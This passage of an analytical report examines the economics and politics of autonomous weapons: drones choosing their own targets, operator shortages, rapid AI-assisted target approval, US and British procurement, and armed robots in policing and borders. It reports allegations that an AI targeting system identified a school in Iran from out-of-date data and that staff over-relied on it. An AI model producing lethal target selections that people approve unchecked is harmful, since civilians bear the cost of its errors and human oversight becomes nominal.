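For one person to handle many drones, the drones must fly themselves, but the person could still choose each target, provided the communication links hold and the decisions do not all come at once. If a flight lasts 20 minutes and each choice takes 20 seconds, one operator could in theory choose targets for 60 drones whose arrivals were evenly spaced. If 200 drones arrive within the same minute, the operator has 0.3 seconds for each. Staggering the arrivals would give the operator more time, but one purpose of a swarm is to overwhelm the defences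 by arriving together.

### Wages and the shortage of pilots

An extension of the cost-per-hit formula shows how much an army saves by having each operator handle more drones. Let *w* be the cost of one operator's time for a sortie, including a share of training, and let *n* be the number of drones the operator handles at once. A drone and its module cost *C* + *m*, and the drone hits with probability *kp*, so the cost per hit is (*C* + *m* + *w*/*n*)/(*kp*).

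If the $1,000 drone carries a $150 module and *w* is $100, a sortie costs $1,250 with one drone per operator and $1,160 with ten, a saving of about 7%. If the hit rate falls by more than about 7% in relative terms, for example from 50% to below 46.4%, the army pays more per hit than it did with one drone per operator. The table gives the saving for other invented combinations. Each percentage is also the largest relative fall in the hit rate the army could accept without paying more per hit.

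| Drones per operator | $1,150 drone, *w* = $100 | $480 drone, *w* = $100 | $1,150 drone, *w* = $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 9% | 23% |
| 10 | 7% | 16% | 42% |
| 200 | 8% | 17% | 46% |

Almost all of the saving comes from the first few drones assigned to each operator. Going from ten drones to 200 saves little more, because at ten the operator is already a tiny share of the total cost. Wages matter more when the drone is very cheap or the operator very expensive, and they would make little difference to the total for a costly aircraft.

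A saving of 7% leaves little room for error. When a pilot marks the target, the hit rate depends on how well the software steers. When the software also chooses the target, that rate is multiplied by the chance that it picks a suitable object. If the software steers equally well but picks correctly nine times in ten, the hit rate falls by 10%, and the army pays more per hit than it did with one operator per drone.

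If Transformer is right that skilled pilots are still more accurate than the machines, the gap is probably larger than that. But its claim is general, and a proper comparison would test both on the same targets, in the same weather and under the same jamming. The pilots also lose their advantage when they lose the link. The case for letting software choose the target is therefore weakest where an army has good pilots and good links, and saving on wages alone is a poor reason to do it there.

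The calculation changes if the army cannot find enough operators at any wage. Suppose it has 3,000 drones to use each day but only 100 operators, who can each fly ten sorties a day. Flying one drone at a time, they use 1,000 drones and, at a hit rate of 40%, score 400 hits. If each operator instead handles three drones at a time, and the drones choose their own targets, the army can use all 3,000. Even if the hit rate halves to 20%, it scores 600 hits.

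The cost per hit has meanwhile risen from $3,125 to about $5,900. An army that looked only at this measure would reject the change, but one with 2,000 unused drones in a warehouse and an offensive to stop would probably accept it. It would implicitly value an operator's time at no less than $3,450 per sortie, the value of *w* at which the two methods cost the same per hit. With ten drones per operator and an unlimited supply of drones, the hit rate could fall by up to 90% before the number of hits went down.

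A shortage of operators can thus be a much stronger pressure than their wages, but only while the army has more drones than its operators can fly. If it had 1,000 drones a day, the same change would cut its hits from 400 to 200. Some evidence, such as the lack of fibre-optic pilots in Russian units near Kharkiv, suggests that trained operators are the tighter limit. The enemy also targets operators, and an army cannot replace an experienced one in a week.

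Last-mile autonomy already helps an army that has enough soldiers but too few skilled pilots, because soldiers learn to use it quickly. Letting the software choose the target helps an army that is short of people overall, or one that wants to launch more drones at once than its people can attend to.

### Deaths that cost the buyer nothing

These calculations leave out the external cost of a mistaken death. One way to include it is to add the probability of a wrongful death, multiplied by a dollar value for the loss, to the cost of each sortie. Any value is arbitrary, but suppose it is $1 million. Moving from one drone per operator to ten saves $90 a sortie. If letting software choose targets adds more than nine wrongful deaths per 100,000 sorties, the added harm exceeds the saving.

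The army saves the $90 either way, and often nobody makes it compensate the people its mistakes harm. Russia is unlikely to compensate the families in Zaporizhzhia, so the strike cost it about as much as any other drone that missed. Software might eventually make fewer such mistakes than a tired pilot, but an army that does not pay for them has little financial reason to buy better software.

Sometimes the harm falls on someone whose support the army needs. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility struck one in Latvia, a NATO member that supports Ukraine. Kyiv blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military was considering another theory, that the drones had locked on to the wrong facility by themselves, perhaps after jamming confused them. Ukraine depends on its allies, so it has a much stronger interest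 in preventing a repeat than it would if the strike had harmed only strangers.

*Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), written for the London charity Action on Armed Violence, criticises Britain's defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm while it plans for more autonomous targeting. Without such records, a ministry can measure how many more targets its software finds but not how many more bystanders die.

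### Approving targets by the hundred

An army's wish to get more strikes out of each person can weaken human choice of targets even when a person formally makes that choice. According to +972 Magazine and the Guardian, the Israeli systems Lavender and The Gospel generate and rank targets for people to approve, with Lavender listing people and The Gospel listing buildings. But Israel's army told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources.

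The reported review times are the most important part of the dispute. In +972 Magazine's 2024 report, an unnamed intelligence officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target. At that pace, one officer could approve 180 targets an hour. At ten minutes per target, the same work would take 30 officers. Shortening the review saves labour, just as giving each operator more drones does. If the officer's account is right, a person was still in the loop but had time to check very little. The army's denial concerns what the software does and its general procedure, so it does not settle how long officers spent on each target.

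People who work quickly with software also tend to trust it, even over contrary evidence or their own perceptions, a habit called automation bias. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* cites a Bloomberg report that some staff at US Central Command, which carried out a strike on a school in Iran in 2026, had relied too much on the AI in their targeting system, Maven. An algorithm reportedly identified the target from out-of-date data, and human checks failed to catch the error, according to *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026). These remain allegations, and old data could also have misled a human analyst. But reviewers are there to catch such errors, and a long queue leaves them less time to check.

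Carey thinks that approvals of this kind are worse than none, because a human is signing off on a machine's judgement. He would have commanders decide in advance which targets a system may attack, in which areas and for how long, and would drop approval of each strike. Someone who shares his objection could instead propose sending each officer fewer targets. But that would mean either carrying out fewer strikes or paying more officers, so an army under pressure to produce more strikes is likely to prefer Carey's proposal.

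### The British debate

Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In 2024, the government told the United Nations that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. The Financial Times reported that by May 2026, some defence officials wanted to make human involvement in choosing targets optional. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the newspaper that a human must always be in the loop, but that it must be possible to take the human out "when required", because adversaries would not care about having one. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) noted that other NATO countries were also debating whether to relax such limits.

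Carey calls the minister's position contradictory. Carns said it was consistent with existing policy, and pointed out that some British missiles already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. The policy is vague enough to allow this because it does not define what human involvement is appropriate in each context. Jessica Dorsey, a specialist in international law at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that no specific British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions, though doing so could significantly strain the law on responsibility and the protection of civilians.

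Carns's argument about adversaries is weaker than it sounds. An enemy that removes its people from targeting decisions gains an advantage only if its weapons then work better, by surviving jamming, reacting sooner or flying in greater numbers. Otherwise, Britain would have no military reason to copy it. The argument is strongest for defence against fast or massed attacks and for places where no communications link survives, but it gives little support to a general permission for machines to choose targets.

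Britain is also creating demand for volume. Its 2025 defence review promised a tenfold increase in "lethality" within ten years. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026) describes Asgard, a programme meant to help deliver that increase with software that speeds up targeting decisions. According to UK Defence Journal, researchers who studied the related Digital Targeting Web concluded that goals such as a set number of targets in a set time can increase lethality but risk removing human perception and judgement.

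The government that took office later in 2026 has kept up the pace. On 24 August, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that made Britain the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. Ukrainian footage would supply many of the pictures a classifier needs, so the agreement makes it cheaper for Britain to build weapons that choose their own targets, whether or not ministers change the policy. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use military AI.

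## Who pays for these weapons, and what does the money reward?

The largest sums under discussion for uncrewed and autonomous weapons are American, and Congress has not approved most of them. In 2023, the Pentagon launched Replicator to field thousands of drones cheap enough to lose ("attritable" drones). It requested $500 million for Replicator in fiscal year 2025. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), created in 2025, has since absorbed Replicator. Task & Purpose reports that the group received $225.9 million for 2026 and that the Pentagon wants nearly $54 billion for it in 2027.

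DefenseScoop (2026) put the increase at more than 24,000%, which is arithmetically correct but compares budgets that cover different things. The 2026 money paid for a new office, whereas the 2027 request covers "all unmanned efforts", including training and upkeep, a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose. The group would also have up to five years to spend the 2027 money. Spread evenly over five years, the $53.6 billion would come to $10.7 billion a year, still about 47 times the 2026 amount.

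### What is in the $53.6 billion?

The breakdown below comes from the *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) by the Department of War, the Trump administration's secondary name for the Defense Department.

| Part of the request | Amount | Share | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset purchases and industrial demand signal | $16.9bn | 31% | Uncrewed aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles |
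| Counter-drone systems | $14.4bn | 27% | Interceptors and other defences, with protection extended to more than 250 sites |
| Contested logistics | $13.5bn | 25% | Leased depots, container platforms and commercial transport |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5bn | 8% | Software and interfaces that let uncrewed systems work together |
| Force generation | $4.3bn | 8% | Staff, training, exercises and upkeep |

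No budget line is specifically for target selection, and a quarter of the money would go to depots and transport. The closest line is collaborative autonomy, which includes "intent-based tasking", where a person gives the machines a goal and they work out how to reach it. The goal could be to watch a strait. It could also be to find and destroy every launcher in a valley, which would leave target selection to the software. The public document does not specify which kinds of goals the machines would be given, and further details are classified.

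Spending on weapons that select their own targets could also exceed the $4.5 billion. An attack drone bought under the first line might come with software that selects targets, and an automatic gun that shoots down drones selects its own, much as the Phalanx does. The headline figure therefore covers uncrewed warfare in general, and the public breakdown doesn't show how much would go to such weapons.

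Much of the equipment will probably need pilots for some time. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a former Army aviation officer finds that drone autonomy still depends heavily on pilots. He reports that the best object-detection software that fits on a small onboard computer performs roughly 30% worse than its laboratory version, and that smaller drones cannot carry the extra sensors and processors that would help.

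The request does favour quantity, though. According to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*, a separate $1 billion programme aims to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years, at about $2,900 each. At that price, the $16.9 billion line would buy 5.7 million. The Pentagon won't spend the whole line on small drones, but Hegseth has spoken of eventually buying millions of attack drones. An army with that many drones could easily run short of people to fly them, which would give it a strong reason to let software choose targets.

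The phrase "industrial demand signal" means some of the buying is meant to persuade companies to build factories. The official who spoke to Task & Purpose said the group would spend heavily at first and then scale back, keeping production lines active without making too many drones. A later government that wanted fewer drones would have to disappoint the manufacturers, workers and local politicians who relied on those lines.

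### How much has Congress approved?

By early December 2026, Congress had approved none of the money the Pentagon requested for 2027. Part of the request was for discretionary spending, which goes through the annual defence bills. The rest, $350 billion across the whole department, would come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget measures by simple majority. The Congressional Research Service lists $53.6 billion for DAWG under reconciliation and $1 billion as discretionary spending, so about 98% of the group's request depends on a bill that Congress has not advanced.

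In October, Hegseth said he was seeking roughly $50 billion through reconciliation to scale up autonomous and robotic systems. It is unclear whether this was new money. Oliverio's *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) calls it separate from the $53.6 billion, but adds that the budget request does not establish whether the two overlap. The two probably overlap, because the $53.6 billion was already part of the reconciliation request. Separate sums would also exceed $100 billion, whereas Primary Ignition's *Pentagon Drone Production Funding Push Reaches $50B in New Reconciliation* (2026) cites a Federal News Network total of more than $55 billion. That total includes $1.2 billion that Congress approved in an earlier reconciliation law.

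Congress is unlikely to approve the larger sum. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reports that Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, also thinks Congress is out of time.

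The committees have been willing to fund a smaller effort. Both armed services committees and the House appropriators supported the $1 billion. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* proposed an additional $3 billion for DAWG. If this is added to the first $1 billion, the group would get $4 billion, about 7% of the Pentagon's request but nearly 18 times its 2026 funding. The full Senate still has to vote and then agree on a text with the House. UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for 2027 defense* notes that temporary government funding expires on 11 December.

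The dispute is mostly over how to fund drones, not whether to buy them. The Senate appropriators' *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that one-off payments do not give companies the stable signal they need to invest in research and production. It adds that the department had committed only half of the previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. House appropriators called the approach "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Regular funding would probably make the shift to uncrewed weapons slower at first but harder to reverse.

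Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that if Congress refused the reconciliation money, the department would consider giving up some of its costlier conventional weapons to keep buying cheap drones, ExecutiveGov reports. He may have been bargaining, since each of those weapons has supporters in Congress.

### What Project Agincourt rewards

Hegseth created Project Agincourt on 30 September 2026 to prepare a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader, leads it with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who previously developed uncrewed systems. Hegseth calls its purchasing model "warfighting acquisition". *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a model that has soldiers and entrepreneurs work together in quick rounds of testing and revision, and moves decisions and money closer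 to frontline units.

The project has less power than its publicity suggests. The National Law Review describes a small office that will recommend how to spend money, while the Army, Navy and Air Force keep most of the budget and do most of the buying. The president could create the command himself, but the special purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may require legislation. A Senate bill would create a similar command with more limited purchasing powers.

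In an October letter quoted by MeriTalk, West and Strasiser wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide which systems grow and which they cut. Their November memo, which Vincent obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), gives the command's mission as building "cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange". A cost exchange compares what each side spends or loses in an engagement. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS gave Task & Purpose an example of winning one, in which a $100,000 drone destroys a radar worth millions.

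Neither civilian harm nor human control is among the results named in the published passages. The Pentagon has not abandoned either concern, since Directive 3000.09 still requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force. But such a rule only sets a minimum. A company that goes beyond it, for example by giving operators more time to abort, earns nothing extra, and it loses the contract if the change reduces its weapon's hits.

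This could affect the software. In a hypothetical competition, a company enters 100 attack drones that cost $1,000 each and select their own targets. The company must decide how confident the software should be before a drone strikes.

| Setting | Correct hits | Wrong objects hit | No hit | Cost per correct hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 1 | 49 | $2,000 |
| Loose | 58 | 6 | 36 | $1,724 |

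A judge who looks only at the cost per correct hit will prefer the loose setting, which hits six times as many wrong objects. If the judge charged the company more than about $3,300 for each wrong object it hit, the strict setting would win. The buyer could therefore reverse the incentive with a charge that would be tiny for hitting a car with people in it. But someone would have to count the wrong strikes, which is easier on a test range than in combat.

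Performance tests reward some kinds of care. Soldiers will not want a weapon that attacks their own vehicles, and Steckler argues that trust will determine how widely armed forces use AI. He recommends that the Pentagon invest in testing, including deliberate attempts to make systems fail, and keep meaningful human authority over the use of force. Hegseth seems more concerned with delay. "I want you to tell me which rules can be signed away," he told officials in October, according to Primary Ignition. He was talking about obstacles to adoption in general, so the remark does not show that he wants to remove the limits on autonomous weapons.

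Counting output can also mislead the buyer. Steckler reports that computer vision raised the number of targets the American military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding the Claude language model to the Maven targeting system raised it to 5,000. The military struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran. A company paid for faster targeting would have met its goal, but in Steckler's view the strikes did not produce strategic success. He compares the target counts with the counts of sorties and bombs in Vietnam.

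### Software sold apart from the aircraft

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet that the US Air Force intends to fly alongside crewed fighters, has much firmer funding. The Pentagon requested $2.58 billion for it in the regular 2027 budget, more than twice the regular request for DAWG. The Congressional Research Service lists figures from three committees, which supported between $2.44 billion and the full amount.

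General Atomics and Anduril built the first two designs, but the Air Force chose other companies to supply the mission software, which handles tasks such as coordinating with other aircraft. RTX supplied it for the General Atomics jet, and Shield AI supplied it for Anduril's YFQ-44A. Both suppliers follow a government-owned architecture, a common set of rules for connecting software to the aircraft, so the Air Force can in principle replace the software without replacing the jet.

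Separate contracts stop an aircraft maker from charging whatever it likes for later upgrades. They also create companies that mainly sell autonomy, which grow by putting their existing software into more kinds of vehicle. In 2025, the Pentagon agreed to pay Auterion, an American-German company, about $50 million for 33,000 guidance kits for Ukrainian drones. That is roughly $1,500 a kit, five times the $300 Steckler gives for The Fourth Law's module, although the two products differ and the contract may include support.

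Separating the software from the aircraft also affects human control. A software update could let a jet that waits for a pilot to approve each target select targets itself, and legislators would see no new aircraft in the budget. But if the Air Force owns the connection between software and weapon, it can require every supplier to include the same approval step. It would have less leverage if one company owned the whole system.

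### Investors who need growth

Private investors have put large sums into these companies. Anduril, which makes drones, missiles and surveillance systems, raised $2.5 billion in June 2025 at a valuation of $30.5 billion, more than double its valuation ten months earlier. Shield AI raised $240 million in March 2025 at a valuation of $5.3 billion. Helsing, a German company that began with military software and now also makes attack drones, raised €600 million in June 2025 at a reported valuation of about €12 billion. Auterion raised $130 million in September 2025.

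In 2025, investors valued Anduril at about $30 billion, some 30 times its 2024 revenue of about $1 billion. Lockheed Martin, the largest American defence contractor, was worth roughly one and a half times its sales. If investors eventually value Anduril at the same multiple of sales as Lockheed, it will need to sell about $20 billion a year just to keep its 2025 valuation. That is more than the $16.9 billion the Pentagon wants for uncrewed systems, which the Pentagon could spread over several years. Anduril sells many products besides uncrewed systems and may deserve a higher multiple, but its investors clearly expect the market to become much larger.

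Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, believes such expectations change how armed forces think. The title of her article *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* borrows a Silicon Valley term for growing as fast as possible, even wastefully, to dominate a market. Most of a venture fund's investments fail or return little, so it depends on a few that grow enormously. Defence ministries suit such a fund poorly because they buy slowly, from few suppliers, after long testing. Investors and their companies therefore have a reason to change how ministries buy, so they lobby for faster purchasing, hire former officials and warn that rivals are getting ahead. In time, armed forces come to see speed and scale as military virtues and to see people who want more testing or legal review as obstacles.

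The usual reply is that the military's old way of buying weapons needed to change. By the Pentagon's own count in 2022, mergers since the 1990s had reduced its main aerospace and defence contractors from 51 to five. Many of their contracts reimburse costs, which gives them little reason to work quickly or cheaply. Anduril says it develops products with its own money and then offers them for sale, so its investors bear the loss if nobody wants them. As an example of the military's slowness, Steckler notes that the US Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test. He recommends investing in small, specialised companies and discarding failures quickly.

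Both arguments can be right, because the reply is about price and delay, while Schwarz's argument is about what armed forces come to regard as good practice. A new company could halve the price of a drone and also persuade its customer to skip a test that would have found a dangerous fault. Challengers can also become incumbents. SpaceX was once a venture-backed outsider in the launch business. In 2026, Senate appropriators criticised the Space Force for awarding it two contracts worth $6.45 billion in total without meaningful competition, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

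It is harder to show that venture capital causes the change in norms. Ukraine's forces also value speed and constant revision, but they learned this because the enemy adapts every few weeks, not because investors needed a return. American officials cite Ukraine when they explain their reforms. Schwarz's argument seems more persuasive about which lessons those officials take from Ukraine, since investors gain more from the idea that armies should buy quickly than from the idea that controlling a drone by cable prevents jamming.

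### Ukraine's points and marketplace

Ukraine has gone further than the United States in letting soldiers choose what the state buys. Units upload video of their strikes, officials check the footage and award points, and the units spend them on Brave1 Market, a state website where manufacturers list drones and other equipment. The state pays the manufacturer. A company whose drones fail in combat loses orders within weeks, without a ministry having to cancel a programme.

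The points list works as a price list for results. In 2025, destroying a tank earned 40 points, which would buy 21 of Vyriy's drones with a last-mile module at about 10,000 hryvnias a point. By late that year, killing a soldier earned 12 points, enough for about six of those drones. Capturing a soldier alive earned 120 points, enough for about 65, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners.

The reward for captures shows that a military buyer can pay for restraint when restraint is useful to it. There seems to be no comparable payment for calling off a doubtful strike, and one would be hard to design because crews could claim to have spared targets that were never there. A deduction for confirmed civilian harm would be easier to administer, but it would give units a reason not to report the harm. The Fourth Law says that strikes with its module earned extra points. If that is right, the state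 has also used points to promote autonomy.

### Do sellers create the demand?

In Ukraine, sellers have mostly followed demand rather than created it. Crews were losing drones to jamming before anyone sold them an autonomy module, and they have rejected products that investors liked. Steckler recalls that American systems with multimillion-dollar backing performed badly there early in the war and drew criticism from Ukrainian fighters. The firms that later succeeded, including Schmidt's, tested their drones at the front and made them easier to mass-produce. Sellers also don't always exaggerate. In January 2026, the head of The Fourth Law called the state of drone swarming "overstated".

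Sellers have more room to shape demand in the United States, where most units are not losing drones every day and officials must guess what a future war will require. On the day he launched Agincourt, Hegseth announced Project Meridian to identify the technologies the American military will need. Its directors are Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Palmer Luckey of Anduril and the former politician Newt Gingrich. Luckey may know more about the subject than most officials do, but he will help define needs that his own company could be paid to meet, so he is unlikely to conclude that the Pentagon should buy less autonomy.

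Public money also creates sellers of these weapons. Military commands are already planning around DAWG's budget, including Southern Command, whose new drone unit expects to use the group's resources. Investors can cite the same $53.6 billion budget when they value a company, even though Congress has not approved it. The company can then use the money it raises to hire engineers and lobbyists, and argue that Congress should fund the industry it has built, so demand and promotion reinforce each other.

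China's spending is much harder to trace because the state publishes little about its weapons purchases. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and universities won many of the contracts, but about three-quarters of the organisations with at least two were newer suppliers that reported no state ownership. The notices exclude secret work and rarely show whether a weapon would select its own targets. They suggest that private companies compete for military AI work in China too, so some commercial pressure would likely remain there even if American investors left the business.

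## Will commercial robots carry lethal force into policing, borders and private security?

Some Chinese robot makers do not need military orders. Unitree, which started in Hangzhou in 2016 as a civilian company, sold 33,294 four-legged robots and 5,632 humanoids between 2023 and 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Its annual revenue grew more than tenfold over that period, to 1.7 billion yuan (about $250 million). A robot that can carry a camera up stairs can also carry a gun, and a police force or security firm can buy one as easily as an army can. So far, though, nearly all the robotic force used outside war has come from weapons that people aim and fire remotely, and it is still mostly a prediction that machines will choose targets there.

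### What the robots cost

The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell from 593,400 yuan (about $85,000) in 2023, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*, to 167,600 yuan (about $24,000) in the first three quarters of 2025, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026). Part of this 72% fall came from introducing smaller, cheaper models, so it overstates how much the price of any one model fell. Prices could probably fall further. Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026) reports a 60% gross margin for the company's core businesses. If its humanoids have a similar margin, a $24,000 robot costs less than $10,000 to make.

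The table compares some prices. The Go2 and G1 prices are approximate figures from a trade site, Robotics Press, and the others date from different years.

| Robot | Type | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 | Four-legged | About $2,700 |
| Unitree G1 | Humanoid | About $16,000 |
| Boston Dynamics Spot | Four-legged | $74,500 at its 2020 launch |
| Knightscope K5 | Wheeled security robot | About $9 an hour to lease (New York police, 2023) |
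| Foundation Phantom MK-1 | Humanoid | $100,000 a year to lease, or about $300,000 to buy |

No army is known to have ordered legged robots in the numbers that Unitree sells, so civilian customers pay for most of the development, as they do for other dual-use products. The size of the market also limits a maker's control over how its robots are used. Unitree and five other companies pledged in 2022 not to arm their robots, but a US Marine unit test-fired a rocket launcher from a Unitree robot dog the following year, according to Robotics Press.

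American agencies may not be able to buy robots at Chinese prices. Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers* reports that the United States banned most imports of new humanoid models in July 2026, and that a robot counts as foreign unless domestic parts make up more than 65% of its cost. Punto Informatico's *Pentagono ordina i primi robot soldato per le missioni ad alto rischio* puts China's share of the world humanoid market at 85%, so the ban removes most of the competition. One Phantom costs about as much as 12 Unitree humanoids at their 2025 average price.

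### Foundation's Phantom

Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco startup that counts the president's son Eric Trump as an investor and adviser, makes the Phantom robot for factories and armies. It is best known for its $24 million in Pentagon contracts. IBTimes UK's *Eric Trump-Backed Military Robot Startup Touted $24M Pentagon Deal* relays findings by CNBC and WIRED that Foundation inherited several of these contracts by buying Boardwalk Robotics and got others through a research partner. The contracts pay for research and trials, not a fleet. At $300,000 per robot, the government price that InfoCom cites from Reuters, $24 million would buy only 80.

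Foundation sent two Phantoms to Ukraine in February 2026 for tests in logistics and reconnaissance, according to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son*. The tests showed that the robots needed stronger joints, longer battery life and the ability to stand up after a fall, as РБК-Україна's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* reported. In May, the company released a video of a Phantom loading a mortar, in which it "moves gingerly", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Armed robots are on the horizon*. Loading a mortar does not require the robot to choose a target.

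Sankaet Pathak, Foundation's chief executive, wants the robots to do much more and would arm them if the US military asked. "Today, no one has asked us to weaponize them," he told Marcus of The Independent in *Robot soldiers are being built in America to fight tomorrow’s wars*. The company says a person would keep the final decision on force. Pathak has also described reducing human involvement as the robots improve, starting where speed matters most, such as when a robot has less than a minute to act and could save lives. An operator with a working video link can often approve a shot in well under a minute, so his example supports relying on a quick operator about as well as it supports autonomy. His case would be stronger inside a concrete building where the radio signal fails, but a robot is also most likely to meet frightened families there.

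It is unclear whether Foundation can deliver any of this soon. By September it had deployed about ten robots, and Pathak called earlier goals such as building 10,000 by the end of 2026 "pretty ambitious". The company unveiled a stronger, weatherproof model in November and plans to start production in early 2027. *Eric Trump-Backed Humanoid Startup Foundation Loses Staff Health Benefits* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had last paid its staff on 15 October.

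Foundation also says it is talking to the Department of Homeland Security about patrolling the Mexican border. Marcus asked the department for comment but reports no confirmation. For now, the Phantom is better evidence that a seller is promoting robots for border work than that border agencies want them.

### Rifles on robot dogs

Armies have gone further with four-legged robots than with humanoids. Ghost Robotics, an American company, showed one with a rifle on its back at an army trade fair in 2021. In 2024, the US Army took a rifle-carrying robot dog to Saudi Arabia to test it against drones, and Marine special operations forces were evaluating a similar one. The Marines' weapon could detect and track possible targets, but an operator had to decide whether to fire.

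China showed its own version at an exercise with Cambodia in May 2024, where an operator steered a robot dog carrying an automatic rifle. Chinese robot dogs and ground vehicles have since moved ahead of infantry in a practice assault, according to InfoCom. Videos of such exercises show that the robots can walk and shoot, but provide little information about how often they fall over, hit what the operator aimed at or lose their connection.

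In each of these trials with public details, a person made the lethal choice. But as with drones, much of the difference between the Marines' weapon and one that makes that choice itself is software.

### Police robots and a school drone

In July 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas, then held out inside a college building. After negotiations failed, police drove a bomb-disposal robot carrying an explosive charge toward him and detonated the charge, killing him. It was the first time American police had deliberately killed someone with a robot. People made every decision. In 2018, a grand jury declined to charge the officers involved.

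The robot had cost about $150,000, but the police had bought it years earlier to protect officers from bombs, so using it as a weapon cost them almost nothing extra. No wave of similar killings followed, though more police forces now have suitable robots. Standoffs in which police cannot safely wait, approach or shoot are probably too rare for the price of a robot to matter much.

On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use robots to kill when lives were in imminent danger and no other option would work. The police department said it had no plans to put guns on its robots but might equip them with explosives. After a week of protests, the board reversed itself by the same margin and sent the question back to a committee. In March 2024, voters gave the police more freedom to use drones, but for pursuit and surveillance.

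In June 2022, days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, the stun-gun maker Axon announced plans for a drone that could fire a Taser at an attacker in a school. Its ethics board had already voted 8–4 against a small police trial of the idea. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The company has since expanded its unarmed police drone business, partly through a 2024 partnership with the drone maker Skydio.

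A Taser is designed to incapacitate, although people have died after police used one on them. Axon also said that a human operator would control the drone, just as officers would have controlled San Francisco's robots. Both proposals failed even though a person would have decided when to use force, so a proposal to let the machine decide would presumably have faced stronger opposition.

### Guns along a fence

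Borders look like a better market for automatic force, because a guard may watch an empty strip of land for years and anyone who enters it is breaking a known rule. In 2010, South Korea tested an armed sentry robot in the demilitarized zone, the SGR-A1, which could detect intruders by itself. Its maker, Samsung Techwin, said a person had to give the order to fire, but some analysts reported that it also had an automatic mode. There is no confirmed case of it choosing and shooting a person.

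South Korea now has stronger reasons to replace sentries. Its low birth rate helped shrink its armed forces by about a fifth in six years, to some 450,000 troops in 2025. A camera that alerts one soldier to movement along several kilometres of fence already saves most of the labour. Letting the gun fire without that soldier's approval would save only the few seconds needed to look at the screen, and it could kill a defector.

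Customers seem to have wanted a person to stay involved in the decision to fire. The South Korean company DoDAAM told the BBC in 2015 that the first version of its Super aEgis II turret could fire automatically, but that all its customers asked for safeguards because they worried the gun might make a mistake. The company then added steps that require a person to authorise firing.

Israel has had remote-controlled machine guns along the Gaza fence since about 2008. Soldiers in control rooms watch the camera feeds and fire with a commander's approval, so a person chooses the target. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used drones to disable cameras and guns on the towers before its fighters crossed. An army could respond by making the guns autonomous enough to keep firing after they lose contact with the control room. That would not help a gun whose cameras had been destroyed, and more soldiers near the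 fence would have helped whether the guns had lost contact or their cameras.

Similar turrets have moved from the fence into places where people live. In 2022, Israel's army installed remote-controlled turrets in the West Bank, at a checkpoint in Hebron and above the Al-Aroub refugee camp. They could fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Software helped track targets, and soldiers pulled the trigger. Crowd control of this kind is ordinarily police work, but the army that introduced the equipment was already policing a civilian population.

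### Southern Command's drone unit

The United States has created a similar overlap at sea. Southern Command, which runs military operations in Latin America and the Caribbean, set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in April 2026. U.S. Southern Command's *SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes the new command's tasks as disrupting drug cartels and "narcoterrorist" networks and responding to natural disasters. In *Southcom creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to build up its drone prowess* (2026), DefenseScoop expected the command's drones to support strikes as well as patrols.

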